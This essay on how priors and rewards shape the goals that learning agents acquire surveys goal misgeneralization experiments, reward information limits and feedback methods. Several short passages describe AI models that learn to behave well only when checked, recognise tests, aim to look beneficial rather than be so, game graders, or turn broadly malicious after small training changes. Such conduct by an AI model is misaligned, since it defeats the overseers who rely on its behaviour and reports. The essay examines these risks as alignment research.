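Neither follows from the fact that the model understands human values. The 20-bit calculation assumed that every example helps to separate the intended concept from the rest. That is reasonable for most of the million concepts, since almost any conversation will separate kindness from an unrelated concept, but not for the concepts closest to the intended one. "Do what is good for this person", "do what this person will thank you for" and "act like the helpful AI in a story" call for the same behaviour in nearly every conversation that a developer would think to include. After the first few examples have eliminated everything else, the prior determines which of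 these the model learns.

A pretrained model's prior also doesn't favour only good values. The same discussion about zookeepers included the point that models learn from people's writing how to be considerate, but also learn ambition and competitiveness. One participant estimated that half the contents of a library may be about how to make humans happy, but reading them does not guarantee good values, since an autocrat can read them too.

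Some evidence suggests that small amounts of training can select a broad character, though not always the intended one. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's write-up of an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, relatively tiny changes to the training data gave models awful personalities in general, and the models even suggested that users steal cargo from ships. The prior can be changed, however. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that identical fine-tuning could lead to different values depending on which documents a model was trained on beforehand.

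The gap between knowing a concept and caring about it is harder to assess. A con artist needs to understand honesty about as well as an honest person does. One critic of the hopeful view argued that learning human values is just part of learning about reality, and is no evidence of what an agent will try to achieve. That goes a little too far for language models, which learn to imitate people before they learn anything else, so their knowledge of kindness comes with some tendency to act kindly. But they can also imitate the con artist. Further training has to make one of these tendencies guide the model's decisions, including those for which it has seen no example.

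Byrnes adds that even an AI that starts out motivated to be helpful may make discoveries that change its basic concepts, as in the earlier example of warmth. If people stay closely involved, they can say what they think of each discovery, but he leans towards pessimism about an AI that makes discoveries by itself for a long time. A commenter objected that the models of the time received far more detailed training in human values than evolution gave people, through court rulings, philosophy books and millions of personal stories. Byrnes replied that he was worried about a kind of open-ended learning that those models did not do, so their good behaviour could not show whether his worry was justified.

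### Gwern's conjecture

The pseudonymous writer Gwern offers the most ambitious form of the hopeful view. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he suggests that people generalise better than neural networks because of how the brain trains, and that networks could train the same way.

Gwern builds on an effect called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, the network sometimes switches to an actual method of calculation and starts getting new problems right. He proposes to cause this switch deliberately in language models. Developers would train a far larger network than usual, perhaps with 100 trillion parameters, on a small, varied and heavily filtered set of texts. They would repeatedly raise the learning rate high enough to "catapult" the network out of solutions based on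 memorisation.

Gwern thinks that if this worked, it would be an exception to the rule that better capabilities do little for alignment. A network trained on a large amount of writing about morality would have learned the underlying structure of human values, as a thoughtful adult has, instead of fragments and tricks. It would then do the right things for the right reasons. He says this would not solve alignment in general, but might provide a genuinely moral AI to start from.

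Gwern rates his own proposal as unlikely, and says there is essentially no research on language models of the size he has in mind. He suggests starting with much cheaper tests on arithmetic and image recognition. We would learn a lot about generalisation from success on these tests, but rather little about morality. Grokking networks can learn several methods for the same arithmetic problem, which is harmless because the methods all give the same answers. But two consistent systems of values can fit the same texts and give different answers in new cases.

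Bushnaq's argument applies fully here. Gwern's method would repair networks' tendency to memorise too much and their weak preference for simple solutions, but Bushnaq does not think those faults are why alignment fails. A network that found the deep structure in a library of moral writing would understand morality better than any network today, but it would still need a reason to act on that understanding.

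### Telling the intended concept from a substitute

Good behaviour in cases like the examples is not enough to show that a few examples selected the right concept, because a model that had learned a close substitute would behave the same way in those cases. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an online essay, describes the aim as making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that we can be confident about situations we cannot check.

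The useful tests are cases where the intended concept and its substitutes call for different actions. For the model that makes people dependent, these might be conversations in which the best advice is to rely on it less, but the user would be happier to hear the opposite. The developers should keep such cases out of training. It would help if the cases came from people who didn't write the training examples, since those who did are likely to overlook the same things again.

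These tests may need far more data than the teaching did. If a substitute leads to bad behaviour in one in 1,000 test cases, the developers need about 3,000 cases to be fairly sure of seeing it, as with the rare mazes. They could teach a model a goal with 20 examples and still need thousands of cases to show that it was the right goal. Sample efficiency reduces only the number of teaching examples, so part of the reviewing time it saves has to go into testing.

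How widely good behaviour generalises is also evidence about what a model has learned. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) studies whether rewarding beneficial behaviour in some realistic domains leads to good behaviour in others. Improvement in unrelated domains would be evidence against the model having learned a list of special cases. It would not by itself show whether the model wants to benefit people or only to look beneficial, because wanting to look beneficial could improve behaviour in just as many domains.

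This is harder when models can recognise tests. A model could instead learn the similar goal of behaving well when someone is checking, and it would pass every test it recognised. One commenter thought the whole difficulty was finding test cases that a model would not recognise. Researchers could instead look inside the network, for example by weakening its representation of a user's welfare and seeing whether its decisions change. But tools that use one network to explain another raise the same problem that started the discussion, because they are trained on questions whose answers researchers can verify and then used on questions whose answers researchers can't.

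Researchers could test the hopeful view on existing models. They could give the same few examples to models with different pretraining, then compare the models on cases where the intended concept and similar concepts give different answers. If the models agree on those cases, the examples probably determined which concept they learned. If they differ in line with their pretraining, the prior probably did. Repeating the comparison with learners of different sample efficiency would show whether the more efficient ones need fewer examples to learn the intended concept or just settle sooner on the concept their priors already favoured.

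## Do efficient learners rely more on priors or learn more from each reward?

An agent can get by with few rewards because its prior already favours the right answer, or because it learns a lot from each reward. Only a stronger prior clearly reduces the influence of reward on the agent's goals. The number of rewards an agent needs is roughly

(bits the prior leaves open) / (bits learned per reward)

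Identifying one goal in a million takes 20 bits. If an agent's prior supplies 15 of them and it learns half a bit from each reward, it needs ten rewards. An agent with no preference among the goals also needs ten if it learns two bits from each. The two agents are equally sample-efficient, but rewards supplied only 5 of the first agent's 20 bits and all 20 of the second's.

The argument from priors therefore depends on what makes an agent sample-efficient. Engineers can improve sample efficiency in several ways, which differ in how they affect the goal the agent learns.

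### The information in a pass or fail

Many reinforcement learning tasks for language models end in a single pass or fail. If the agent passes with probability p, the reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The agent cannot learn more than this from the reward about anything, including what to aim at. The table compares it with what a learner gains when someone shows it the correct answer, which is log₂(1/p) bits if the learner would have given that answer with probability p.

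| Chance of success | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

At a 1% success rate, a pass provides 6.6 bits of information, but 99 in 100 attempts fail, and each failure provides only about 0.014 bits. Pretraining is more like seeing the correct answer. Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that each token of text supplies at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it.

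A 2025 article from an AI company, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, derives a limit for policy gradient methods. After each attempt, these methods change the network by

G = S × A

S is the direction of change that would make the attempt more likely. A, the advantage, is how far the reward exceeded the average. S depends on what the agent did and not on how the reward function scored it, so all the information that the update G contains about the reward function R comes from A:

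I(G; R) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ B

Here I(G; R) is the number of bits that G reveals about R, given the training so far, and B is the number of values A can take. If A can take only two values, the limit is one bit per attempt, no matter how large the network is or how long the attempt lasts.

In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so its rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits of information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts, so its limit was 5.3 million bits. A model that never succeeds learns nothing, because its advantage is always zero.

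Thinking Machines cautions that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. Another method might learn much more from an episode, for example by training the agent to predict everything it observes. Such an agent would learn more about the world. The article doesn't say so, but the same reasoning implies that the agent could not learn more about the reward function, because the reward is the only part of the episode that depends on it, unless the agent also sees something like a written instruction or a running score.

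Thirty pass-or-fail rewards can therefore supply at most 30 bits about the reward function, whatever the learning algorithm. That is enough to pick one goal out of a billion, but agents usually get far less. In the maze with the misfiring equipment, a run ended in a reward with probability 0.9 if the reward was for reaching the cheese and 0.3 if it was for reaching the corner. For an agent that considers both goals equally likely, each reward carries 0.97 bits, of which only 0.30 are about the goal and the rest are noise from the equipment.

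A better learning algorithm can use more of the information in each reward, but it can't extract more than the reward contains. Any further efficiency has to come from the prior or from richer feedback.

### Pretraining and meta-learning

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, begins with Ord and Patel's finding that reinforcement learning supplies far fewer bits per token than pretraining. Yet reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates.

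The essay's explanation is that the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with the task. The pretrained model can also almost do the task already, so it needs few bits. Older programs that learned Atari games from scratch had to learn everything from rewards, including how to interpret the screen.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a change can improve a model's reasoning. They froze a language model with 7.6 billion parameters and let reinforcement learning adjust only 13 numbers, which control a fixed set of random changes to the network. The model's score on a standard set of school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. When they instead adjusted the same 13 numbers by training the model to imitate worked solutions, its score reached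 only 83%.

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training used three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The model needed to store only a tiny fraction of that because it had learned most of its mathematics earlier. Morris and colleagues note that it may even have seen similar problems in pretraining.

This result supports the argument from priors about ability, but it is weaker evidence about goals, because 208 bits are far more than the 20 needed to choose one goal in a million. A tiny change to a network can also greatly change its behaviour, so the small size of the update does not show that the model's goals stayed the same.

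Pretraining can also increase the influence of reward. Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that reinforcement learning works only if the model already has some chance of producing the correct solution, which is why companies buy so many demonstrations from human experts. If such demonstrations raise a model's success rate from 0.1% to 10%, each reward carries about 41 times as many bits. But the demonstrations also show the model what experts in the field usually try to achieve, so they probably change its prior over goals too.

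In meta-learning, an agent practises on many tasks to get better at learning new ones. Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Position*, trained a network on small, randomly generated worlds and tested it on grid worlds it had not seen. They compared it with two standard methods that start from scratch. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, much like the value function in the maze. UCB-VI builds a map of where actions lead and uses it to plan. The table gives the median number of episodes each method needed to settle on a good policy.

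| Test world | Meta-learned network | UCB-VI | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid | 6 | 16 | 469 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 6 | 53 | 1,205 |
| FrozenLake, a slippery grid with holes | 27 | 46 | 1,014 |

The network's prior did not favour one particular goal. In the random worlds, many actions earned nothing, and the rest earned rewards whose size and sign varied independently. From these worlds, the network could learn that rewards are usually sparse and that nearby places usually connect, but not where the next goal would be. Identifying which of 25 squares holds the goal takes less than five bits of information, which six episodes can easily supply because the agent gets a score at every step.

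In these toy worlds, a prior can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs while the rewards still determine its goal. The prior matters more when the agent has seen little of the world. Zighem and Vie write that in this case "the prior carries the estimate", but they leave open when it helps and when it misleads.

### Knowing the world without knowing the goal

An agent can have a strong prior over how the world works and a weak one over what to pursue, just as a taxi driver who knows every street in a city still has to ask where the passenger wants to go. Early work on Bayesian reinforcement learning, which Zighem and Vie revive, used separate priors for rewards and for the effects of actions, so an agent could be nearly certain about one and undecided about the other.

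UCB-VI shows that an agent can be much more efficient without a prior that favours the right goal. It starts with no knowledge of the grid or the rewards, yet Q-learning needed 22 to 29 times as many episodes. UCB-VI learns more from each episode because every step, including those that earn no reward, adds to a map it can use for any goal. EfficientZero's advantage over the standard reinforcement learner in *Reason to Play* probably has a similar explanation, although a warm-up on each game complicates that comparison.

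Knowing the world can also make each reward more informative. Suppose the cheese is in one of 1,024 squares, all equally likely, and the agent learns only at the end of a run whether it passed the cheese. An agent that checks one square per run gets about 0.01 bits from its first reward and needs about 500 runs on average to find the cheese. An agent that knows the maze well enough to plan a route through exactly half of the squares where the cheese could still be gets one bit per run and locates the cheese after ten runs.

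Both agents start with the same prior over goals, and the rewards determine what each one learns. The planner is 50 times as efficient only because it chooses better experiments. This shows that an agent can need fewer rewards without depending more on its prior. But like the agent that walked the diagonal, the planner can learn only goals that its prior includes.

*Just Ask for Generalization*, an essay on training general-purpose robots, proposes separating skills from goals. Developers would train a model to imitate many kinds of behaviour, good and bad, and label each example with what it achieved. They would then ask the model for the behaviour they wanted. This request would supply the model's goal, so rewards need not determine it, but the model would still have to understand the request as the developers meant it.

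An agent's world knowledge usually favors some goals over others, at least slightly. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trained an agent in grid worlds without outside reward. A second program searched for goals that were difficult for the agent, and training concentrated on those of medium difficulty. When the agent later had to work out unfamiliar goals from rewards, it adapted better than agents that learned from scratch.

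Pappalardo had to decide what could count as a goal. By default, the agent tried to bring about a certain number of each type of object in the grid. In an alternative version, the goal was an exact arrangement of the grid, including the agent's position. Pappalardo acknowledges that this choice encodes a bias about "which behaviors are worth mastering". An agent that has practised changing the number of objects will probably find goals of that kind sooner than goals about its own position. If later rewards fit both kinds of goal, its practice may determine which one it adopts.

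In language models, the two kinds of prior are even harder to separate. A model learns about the world by predicting what people write, and people often write about what they want. It learns from the same text that kettles boil water and that hosts offer guests tea.

One explanation for why people learn so efficiently is that evolution did the pretraining. Patel objects that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good measures of success for the brain to learn from.

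That is a strong objection to the idea that people inherit detailed knowledge of the world. It is a weaker objection to the idea that they inherit leanings towards certain goals, because a goal may take only a few hundred bits to describe, and even the protein-coding part of the genome can hold hundreds of millions of bits.

A simple experiment could help separate the two priors. Researchers would reward one copy of an agent for some goal and another copy for the opposite goal, then compare how many rewards each copy needed. An agent that learns quickly because it knows the world well should learn to fetch the cheese about as fast as it learns to keep the cheese away from a rival. If an agent needs five rewards to learn one goal and five hundred to learn the other, its prior probably favours the first, provided both tasks require about the same skill.

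### Reusing past experience

Many agents store their past attempts and learn from them repeatedly. This adds no information about the reward function, because the agent sees the same rewards again. It can help the agent learn what it missed earlier, but it cannot distinguish between goals that fit all the stored rewards equally well.

Reusing old attempts helps language models less than it helped older game-playing agents. Atari programs could learn from old attempts without much trouble, but reinforcement learning on language models often becomes unstable or stalls when the attempts come from an outdated version of the model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* suggests that old attempts make the updates less random but slightly wrong. An agent that knows almost nothing can tolerate these errors, but nearly any wrong update makes a carefully tuned pretrained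 model worse.

Stored experience can also preserve an old goal, because its old reward scores act like a prior. In *GoalLadder*, Zakharov and Whiteson (2025) trained simulated robots whose target changed several times during training. Scores from before a change would have kept training the robot to reach the previous target, so they regularly rescored all the stored attempts with the latest reward function. The record of what happened doesn't favor any goal, so after rescoring, a failed attempt at one target can help the robot learn to reach another.

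### Step-by-step grades and teachers

Richer feedback can exceed the one-bit limit. Suppose a model writes a solution in 20 steps. A single grade of right or wrong carries at most one bit. A grader who points out the first wrong step, or confirms that there isn't one, can give 21 different answers, so this feedback carries up to 4.4 bits. Separate right-or-wrong grades for all 20 steps carry up to 20 bits.

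These grades can distinguish between goals that would earn the same final score. A model that solves a problem and a model that guesses what the grader will accept may reach the same answer, but a grader who reads the steps might notice the difference. The grader's mistakes also matter more, because the grader can get any of the 20 grades wrong.

A teacher model can give feedback on every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method in which a student model writes its own attempt and the teacher calculates the probability that it would have written each token. The student is then trained to make tokens less likely if the teacher gave them a low probability. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The method penalised the phrases that led to the student's mistake, but not the wrong final answer, because that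 answer was predictable from those phrases.

To measure the benefit, the company first used reinforcement learning to improve a model's maths, then used the improved model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the teacher's score in under ten updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and needed 50 to 100 times less computation. In another run, a student trained on a single maths problem for 20 updates came close to the teacher's performance, so dense feedback also makes it easier to reuse training data.

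The student saved time because the teacher had already done the searching. Reward had shaped the teacher over 70 updates, and the student copied the result. The student's own prior had relatively little influence, less than the teacher's. Two teachers may earn the same rewards and still have different habits, and a student will learn any habit that affects its teacher's words, even if no reward ever favoured it.

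The number of tokens is also a poor guide to how much a student learns. *Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues) reports that most tokens carry almost no useful signal. A few strong penalties can dominate an update and discourage lines of reasoning that might have worked.

### Written feedback and its interpretation

Written feedback can be more informative still. A ten-letter password has about 141 trillion possibilities, so an agent that is told only "right" or "wrong" after each guess will probably never find it. If the agent is told which letters are correct, it can try all As, then all Bs, and so on, and find the password in at most 26 guesses.

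*Critique-GRPO* (2025) makes the same point about language models. When the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong, finding the one correct answer becomes exponentially harder as answers get longer. The paper also proves that learning from written criticism is no harder than learning from reward, as long as the criticism distinguishes any two hypotheses that predict different rewards.

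The proof relies on the transfer eluder dimension, a measure from *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025). Two hypotheses about what earns reward can both fit all the feedback so far and still predict very different rewards for some new action. The measure is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which this keeps happening. When it is small, an agent can learn a lot about what earns reward from a single comment.

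Comments can even cover situations that never came up in training. An agent that understands "go to the cheese, even if it isn't in the corner" can distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from that of reaching the corner without ever visiting a maze where the cheese is elsewhere.

However, the agent has to understand written feedback to learn from it. The theory includes a "hypothesis verifier", which determines whether a hypothesis fits a comment. A language model has to make this judgment using its own understanding of language, most of which comes from pretraining. With written feedback, the agent therefore relies less on its prior to choose among goals that fit the rewards, but it has to rely on its prior to interpret the feedback.

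For example, a reviewer might write, "You should have told the customer about the delay." At roughly one bit per character, this sentence carries about 50 bits of information, compared with at most one for a thumbs-down. The model might learn to be open with customers, or it might learn to mention delays whenever a reviewer is likely to find out. Both lessons fit the comment, and more comments of the same kind would not favor one over the other.

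This problem is probably smaller with comments than with bare rewards. People wrote both the comment and the text the model learned from, so the model's first interpretation will often be close to what the reviewer meant. If it isn't, the reviewer can explain further. But understanding a comment, like understanding human values, does not guarantee that the model adopts the goal behind it.

*GoalLadder* gives some evidence of how much interpretation matters. Its robots received one written instruction, such as "open the drawer". A pretrained vision-language model compared pairs of images from the robot's attempts and picked the one closer to fulfilling the instruction. The model often made mistakes, so Zakharov and Whiteson gave each candidate image a chess-style rating and updated it after every comparison instead of relying on any single one. The more the robot's current view resembled the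 top-rated image, the higher its reward.

The method succeeded about 95% of the time across seven tasks, compared with about 45% for the best competing method, and nearly matched an agent that received the true reward. So a robot can learn from a single sentence, as long as something corrects errors in interpreting it.

Combining many ratings corrects random errors much better than consistent ones. If the model picks the better of two images 70% of the time, a majority of 25 independent comparisons will be right about 98% of the time. But if the model misunderstands the instruction and prefers the wrong image 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. The target image also contains details the instruction didn't ask for. A picture of an open drawer shows the robot's arm in a certain position, and the robot's reward depends on matching that as well.

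### What each route does to the argument

Current language models get most of their sample efficiency from pretraining, which gives them leanings towards some goals as well as skills. The argument that priors shape goals more than reward does therefore fits them better than it would fit an agent that learned quickly by mapping its world and choosing good experiments. Future agents may well learn in both ways, so the number of rewards they need won't be enough to show how much their priors determine their goals.

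| Route to efficiency | Measured result | Effect on the choice of goal | Bearing on the argument from priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Adjusting 13 numbers raised a maths score from 76% to 91% (Morris and colleagues) | Favours some goals before any reward arrives, but also makes rewards more informative by raising the success rate | Mostly supports it |
| Meta-learning | 6 episodes on a 5 × 5 grid, against 1,205 for Q-learning (Zighem and Vie) | Depends on which goals the agent practised | Supports it if the practice goals were narrow, weakens it if they were varied |
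| World model and planning | 53 episodes on the same grid, against 1,205 (Zighem and Vie) | Speeds up learning for any goal and leaves the choice to rewards | Weakens it |
| Reuse of past experience | 20 updates on one problem nearly matched a teacher, though with dense feedback (Thinking Machines) | Gets more from old rewards, but cannot separate tied goals | Weakens it slightly |
| Step-by-step grades | No separate figure; token-by-token feedback from a teacher is the closest case | Can separate goals that a final score leaves tied | Weakens it |
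| A teacher's token probabilities | Under 10 updates, against 70 for reinforcement learning (Thinking Machines) | Passes on the teacher's habits, including any that came from its own prior | Weakens it for the student, but the teacher's prior still counts |
| Written instructions and criticism | 95% success from one instruction, against 45% for the best competitor (Zakharov and Whiteson) | Can name the goal, even for situations outside training, but the agent has to interpret the words | Weakens it where the meaning is clear, supports it where several readings fit |

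## Which goal an agent learns when the reward fits several

The influence of priors is easiest to measure in small agents that start from random weights, because researchers know every reward these agents have received. Without pretraining, their prior is only their inductive bias and whatever they learned in earlier rounds of training. Experiments on these agents can show how an agent comes to learn one goal when several fit the reward. They don't directly show what happens in an efficient learner, because these agents need millions of steps to learn a simple task.

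### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, always put the coin at the far right end during training. When they later moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Going right had earned the same rewards in training as getting the coin, and the agent had learned to go right.

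They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and doing so in more levels helped further. The reward function was the same throughout. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also found that more varied training on CoinRun prevented the failure.

The original agent's goal is less clear. Training adjusted its policy using a value function, which gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, even though the value function gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall. The same rewards had produced different substitute goals in the policy and the value function.

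### Hundreds of agents in coloured mazes

CoinRun is a single example of a reward that fits several goals, and the researchers designed it so that the agent would learn the wrong one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies such cases systematically. Its agents see an 8 by 8 maze as an image and have to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1, and each step that doesn't reach it gives −0.1. Each run uses a new maze and lasts at most 200 steps.

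An agent that has only encountered red crosses could be pursuing red things, crosses, or only red crosses. To find out which, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first.

Twelve agents each trained on one goal, and the goals covered three colours and four shapes. Copies of each agent then trained on a second goal, which could be any of the eight red or black objects, bringing the total to 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor in the maze, an object that earned no reward. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps, or at least 15,000 mazes. The tests used all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape never used for a goal. Each agent met every pair 100 times.

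The agents' preferences between objects they had never seen together were mostly consistent, though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent picks one object over the other. Under this assumption, an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should pick A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent picked more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

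On average, shape influenced these choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. The agent trained on red crosses went for crosses much more than for red things, but the agent trained on red diamonds had a strong preference for red things and only a weak one for diamonds.

Agents usually kept the values they learned in the first stage after training on the second. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, but had also learned to value crosses. Across all the two-stage agents, features that had appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in otherwise similar agents that had never trained on them.

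When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger and the new one became weaker. For example, an agent that already valued red learned much less about crosses from red crosses than a fresh agent did. The order of the stages therefore mattered for these goals, but Brown and Young saw no strong order effects when the goals had nothing in common.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They call the method latent policy gradients, because it applies a policy gradient to ten hidden (latent) numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. These ten numbers determine a value for each colour and shape, and the value of an object is the sum of the two. If the only object in a maze has value v, the agent reaches it with probability

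Π = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second, or neither are proportional to the exponential of the first object's value, the exponential of the second object's value, and 1, respectively.

The model simulates each stage of training by adjusting the latent numbers to increase

J = Π + τh(Π)

where h(Π) measures how uncertain it is that the agent reaches the goal, and τ controls how much of that uncertainty remains after training. The gradient is zero when v = 1/τ. Training therefore raises the value of the goal object to 1/τ and stops. The fitted τ is 0.698, so every goal ends up with a value of about 1.43.

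The features do not share this rise equally. Suppose the goal has colour c and shape s. If training runs until the gradient is zero, the value of any feature f changes by

(1/τ − v) × [K(f,c) + K(f,s)] / [K(c,c) + K(s,s) + 2K(c,s)]

Here v is the value of the goal object before the stage, and K is a fitted table of how strongly training on one feature affects another. The agent quickly learns features that have large entries for themselves. These entries are 8.88 for crosses, 4.52 for red and 3.50 for diamonds. Entries between different features are mostly small, and some are negative.

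The following example applies these fitted numbers to an agent that trains first on red diamonds and then on red crosses.

| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross | Red cross as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.65 | −0.27 | −1.38 |
| Red diamonds | 0.67 | 0.76 | −0.71 | −0.04 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Red crosses only, for comparison | −0.19 | −0.75 | 1.63 | 1.43 |

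A red diamond starts at −1.76, so the first stage has to raise its value by 3.19. Red gets 56% of this increase and diamond gets 44%. Because the agent already values red by the second stage, that stage raises the value of a red cross by only 1.47, compared with 2.82 for an agent that trains on red crosses from the start. Crosses get about two thirds of the increase in both cases, but because the increase is smaller in the second stage, they end at 0.28 instead of 1.63.

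Both agents were rewarded for exactly the same thing during their last 3 million training steps, but the model predicts that they will choose differently in a maze with a blue cross and a red plus, which neither has trained on. When it reaches one of the two, the agent trained only on red crosses should choose the blue cross 83% of the time, while the agent trained on red diamonds first should choose the red plus 85% of the time.

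Psychologists call this effect blocking. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young point out that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts blocking.

### How well the model predicts

The full model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. The table compares it with simpler versions. The errors are KL divergences, which measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, with zero for a perfect prediction. For the second column of errors, Brown and Young fitted each model only to agents with one stage of training and then tested it on agents with two.

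| Model | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Without effects between different features | 0.177 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

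The second column of errors is more impressive because data from agents that had learned only one goal were enough to predict fairly well how a second goal would change an agent's preferences. A model fitted to agents trained without distractors also predicted the preferences of agents trained with them, with an error of 0.154.

The model's probability for each of the three outcomes is off by about 14 percentage points on average. Excluding runs where the agent reached neither object, the model correctly predicts which object the agent favours only 79% of the time. It also assumes that the effects of colour and shape add up, so it can't represent an agent that wants red crosses but not other red things or other crosses.

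The model's treatment of order is less successful than the worked example suggests. The version that ignores order does almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents, but Brown and Young think their model may not fully capture its effect. The version that uses only the last stage does much worse. An agent's whole reward history therefore seems to matter a lot, and which goal came first seems to matter less. This is weak evidence against the idea that the earliest goal simply locks itself in, though these agents could not protect their goals as a more capable agent might.

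All the agents used the same network design and learning algorithm, and none had more than two stages of training. Each training history was run with only one random seed, so a difference between two particular agents might be due to chance.

### Colour, shape and luck

Earlier experiments suggest that luck can matter a lot. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed colour, whereas Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape.

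In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this preference with more than 1,000 agents. They found that part of the original comparison was unfair because the program shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made the red line invisible about half of the time and the yellow gem about a fifth of the time. After fixing this, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, and most still strongly preferred the gem to the line.

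But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. This happened because computers store an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. Some agents had learned to find the yellow line in the red channel and others in the green. Either worked perfectly in training, so which one an agent learned was arbitrary. The agents' apparent preferences for colour or shape were therefore largely preferences for a channel.

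They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still good at mazes. The random seed changed only each network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on.

A popular guess is that agents learn the simplest goal that fits the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, argues that a simple goal constrains fewer of a network's parameters, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find one. The post offers no experiments. The maze results don't refute the guess, but they make it hard to use, because what counts as simple depends on details such as how the program stores an image. Someone who looked only at the reward function and the pictures would not have predicted that the red and green channels would matter.

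### What abundant reward left open

Brown and Young's agents received millions of reward signals. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up to the original experiment, trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and still learned the wrong goal. Reward can therefore fit several goals even when agents are not sample-efficient. In these experiments, training lacked situations where the intended and learned goals would earn different rewards, and more reward from the same kinds of situations cannot fix that.

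The results support the claim that priors decide which goal an agent learns when the reward fits several, but they also show that earlier rewards can shape those priors. The agent's liking for red was part of its prior in the second stage, and it came from rewards in the first. Developers who choose the whole training history therefore have more control than the last reward function suggests. They could even use blocking on purpose, by teaching an agent to value one feature before training it on a goal that also has another.

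They can also separate the goals directly. A distractor earns no reward, and every step towards it costs 0.1. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red plus. If we ignore the effects between features and assume that all features learn equally fast, Brown and Young's equations push the three feature values in these proportions:

- red: P(neither)
- cross: 1 − P(goal)
- plus: −P(distractor)

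If the agent reaches the goal in half of its runs, the distractor in 40% and neither in 10%, the pushes are 0.1 for red, 0.5 for cross and −0.4 for plus. Without the distractor, red and cross would get the same push. The distractor thus lets the rewards influence whether colour or shape matters, without any change to the reward function. But the trainer has to know that colour and shape could be confused. Such a distractor would not have revealed that the agents were looking at only one colour channel.

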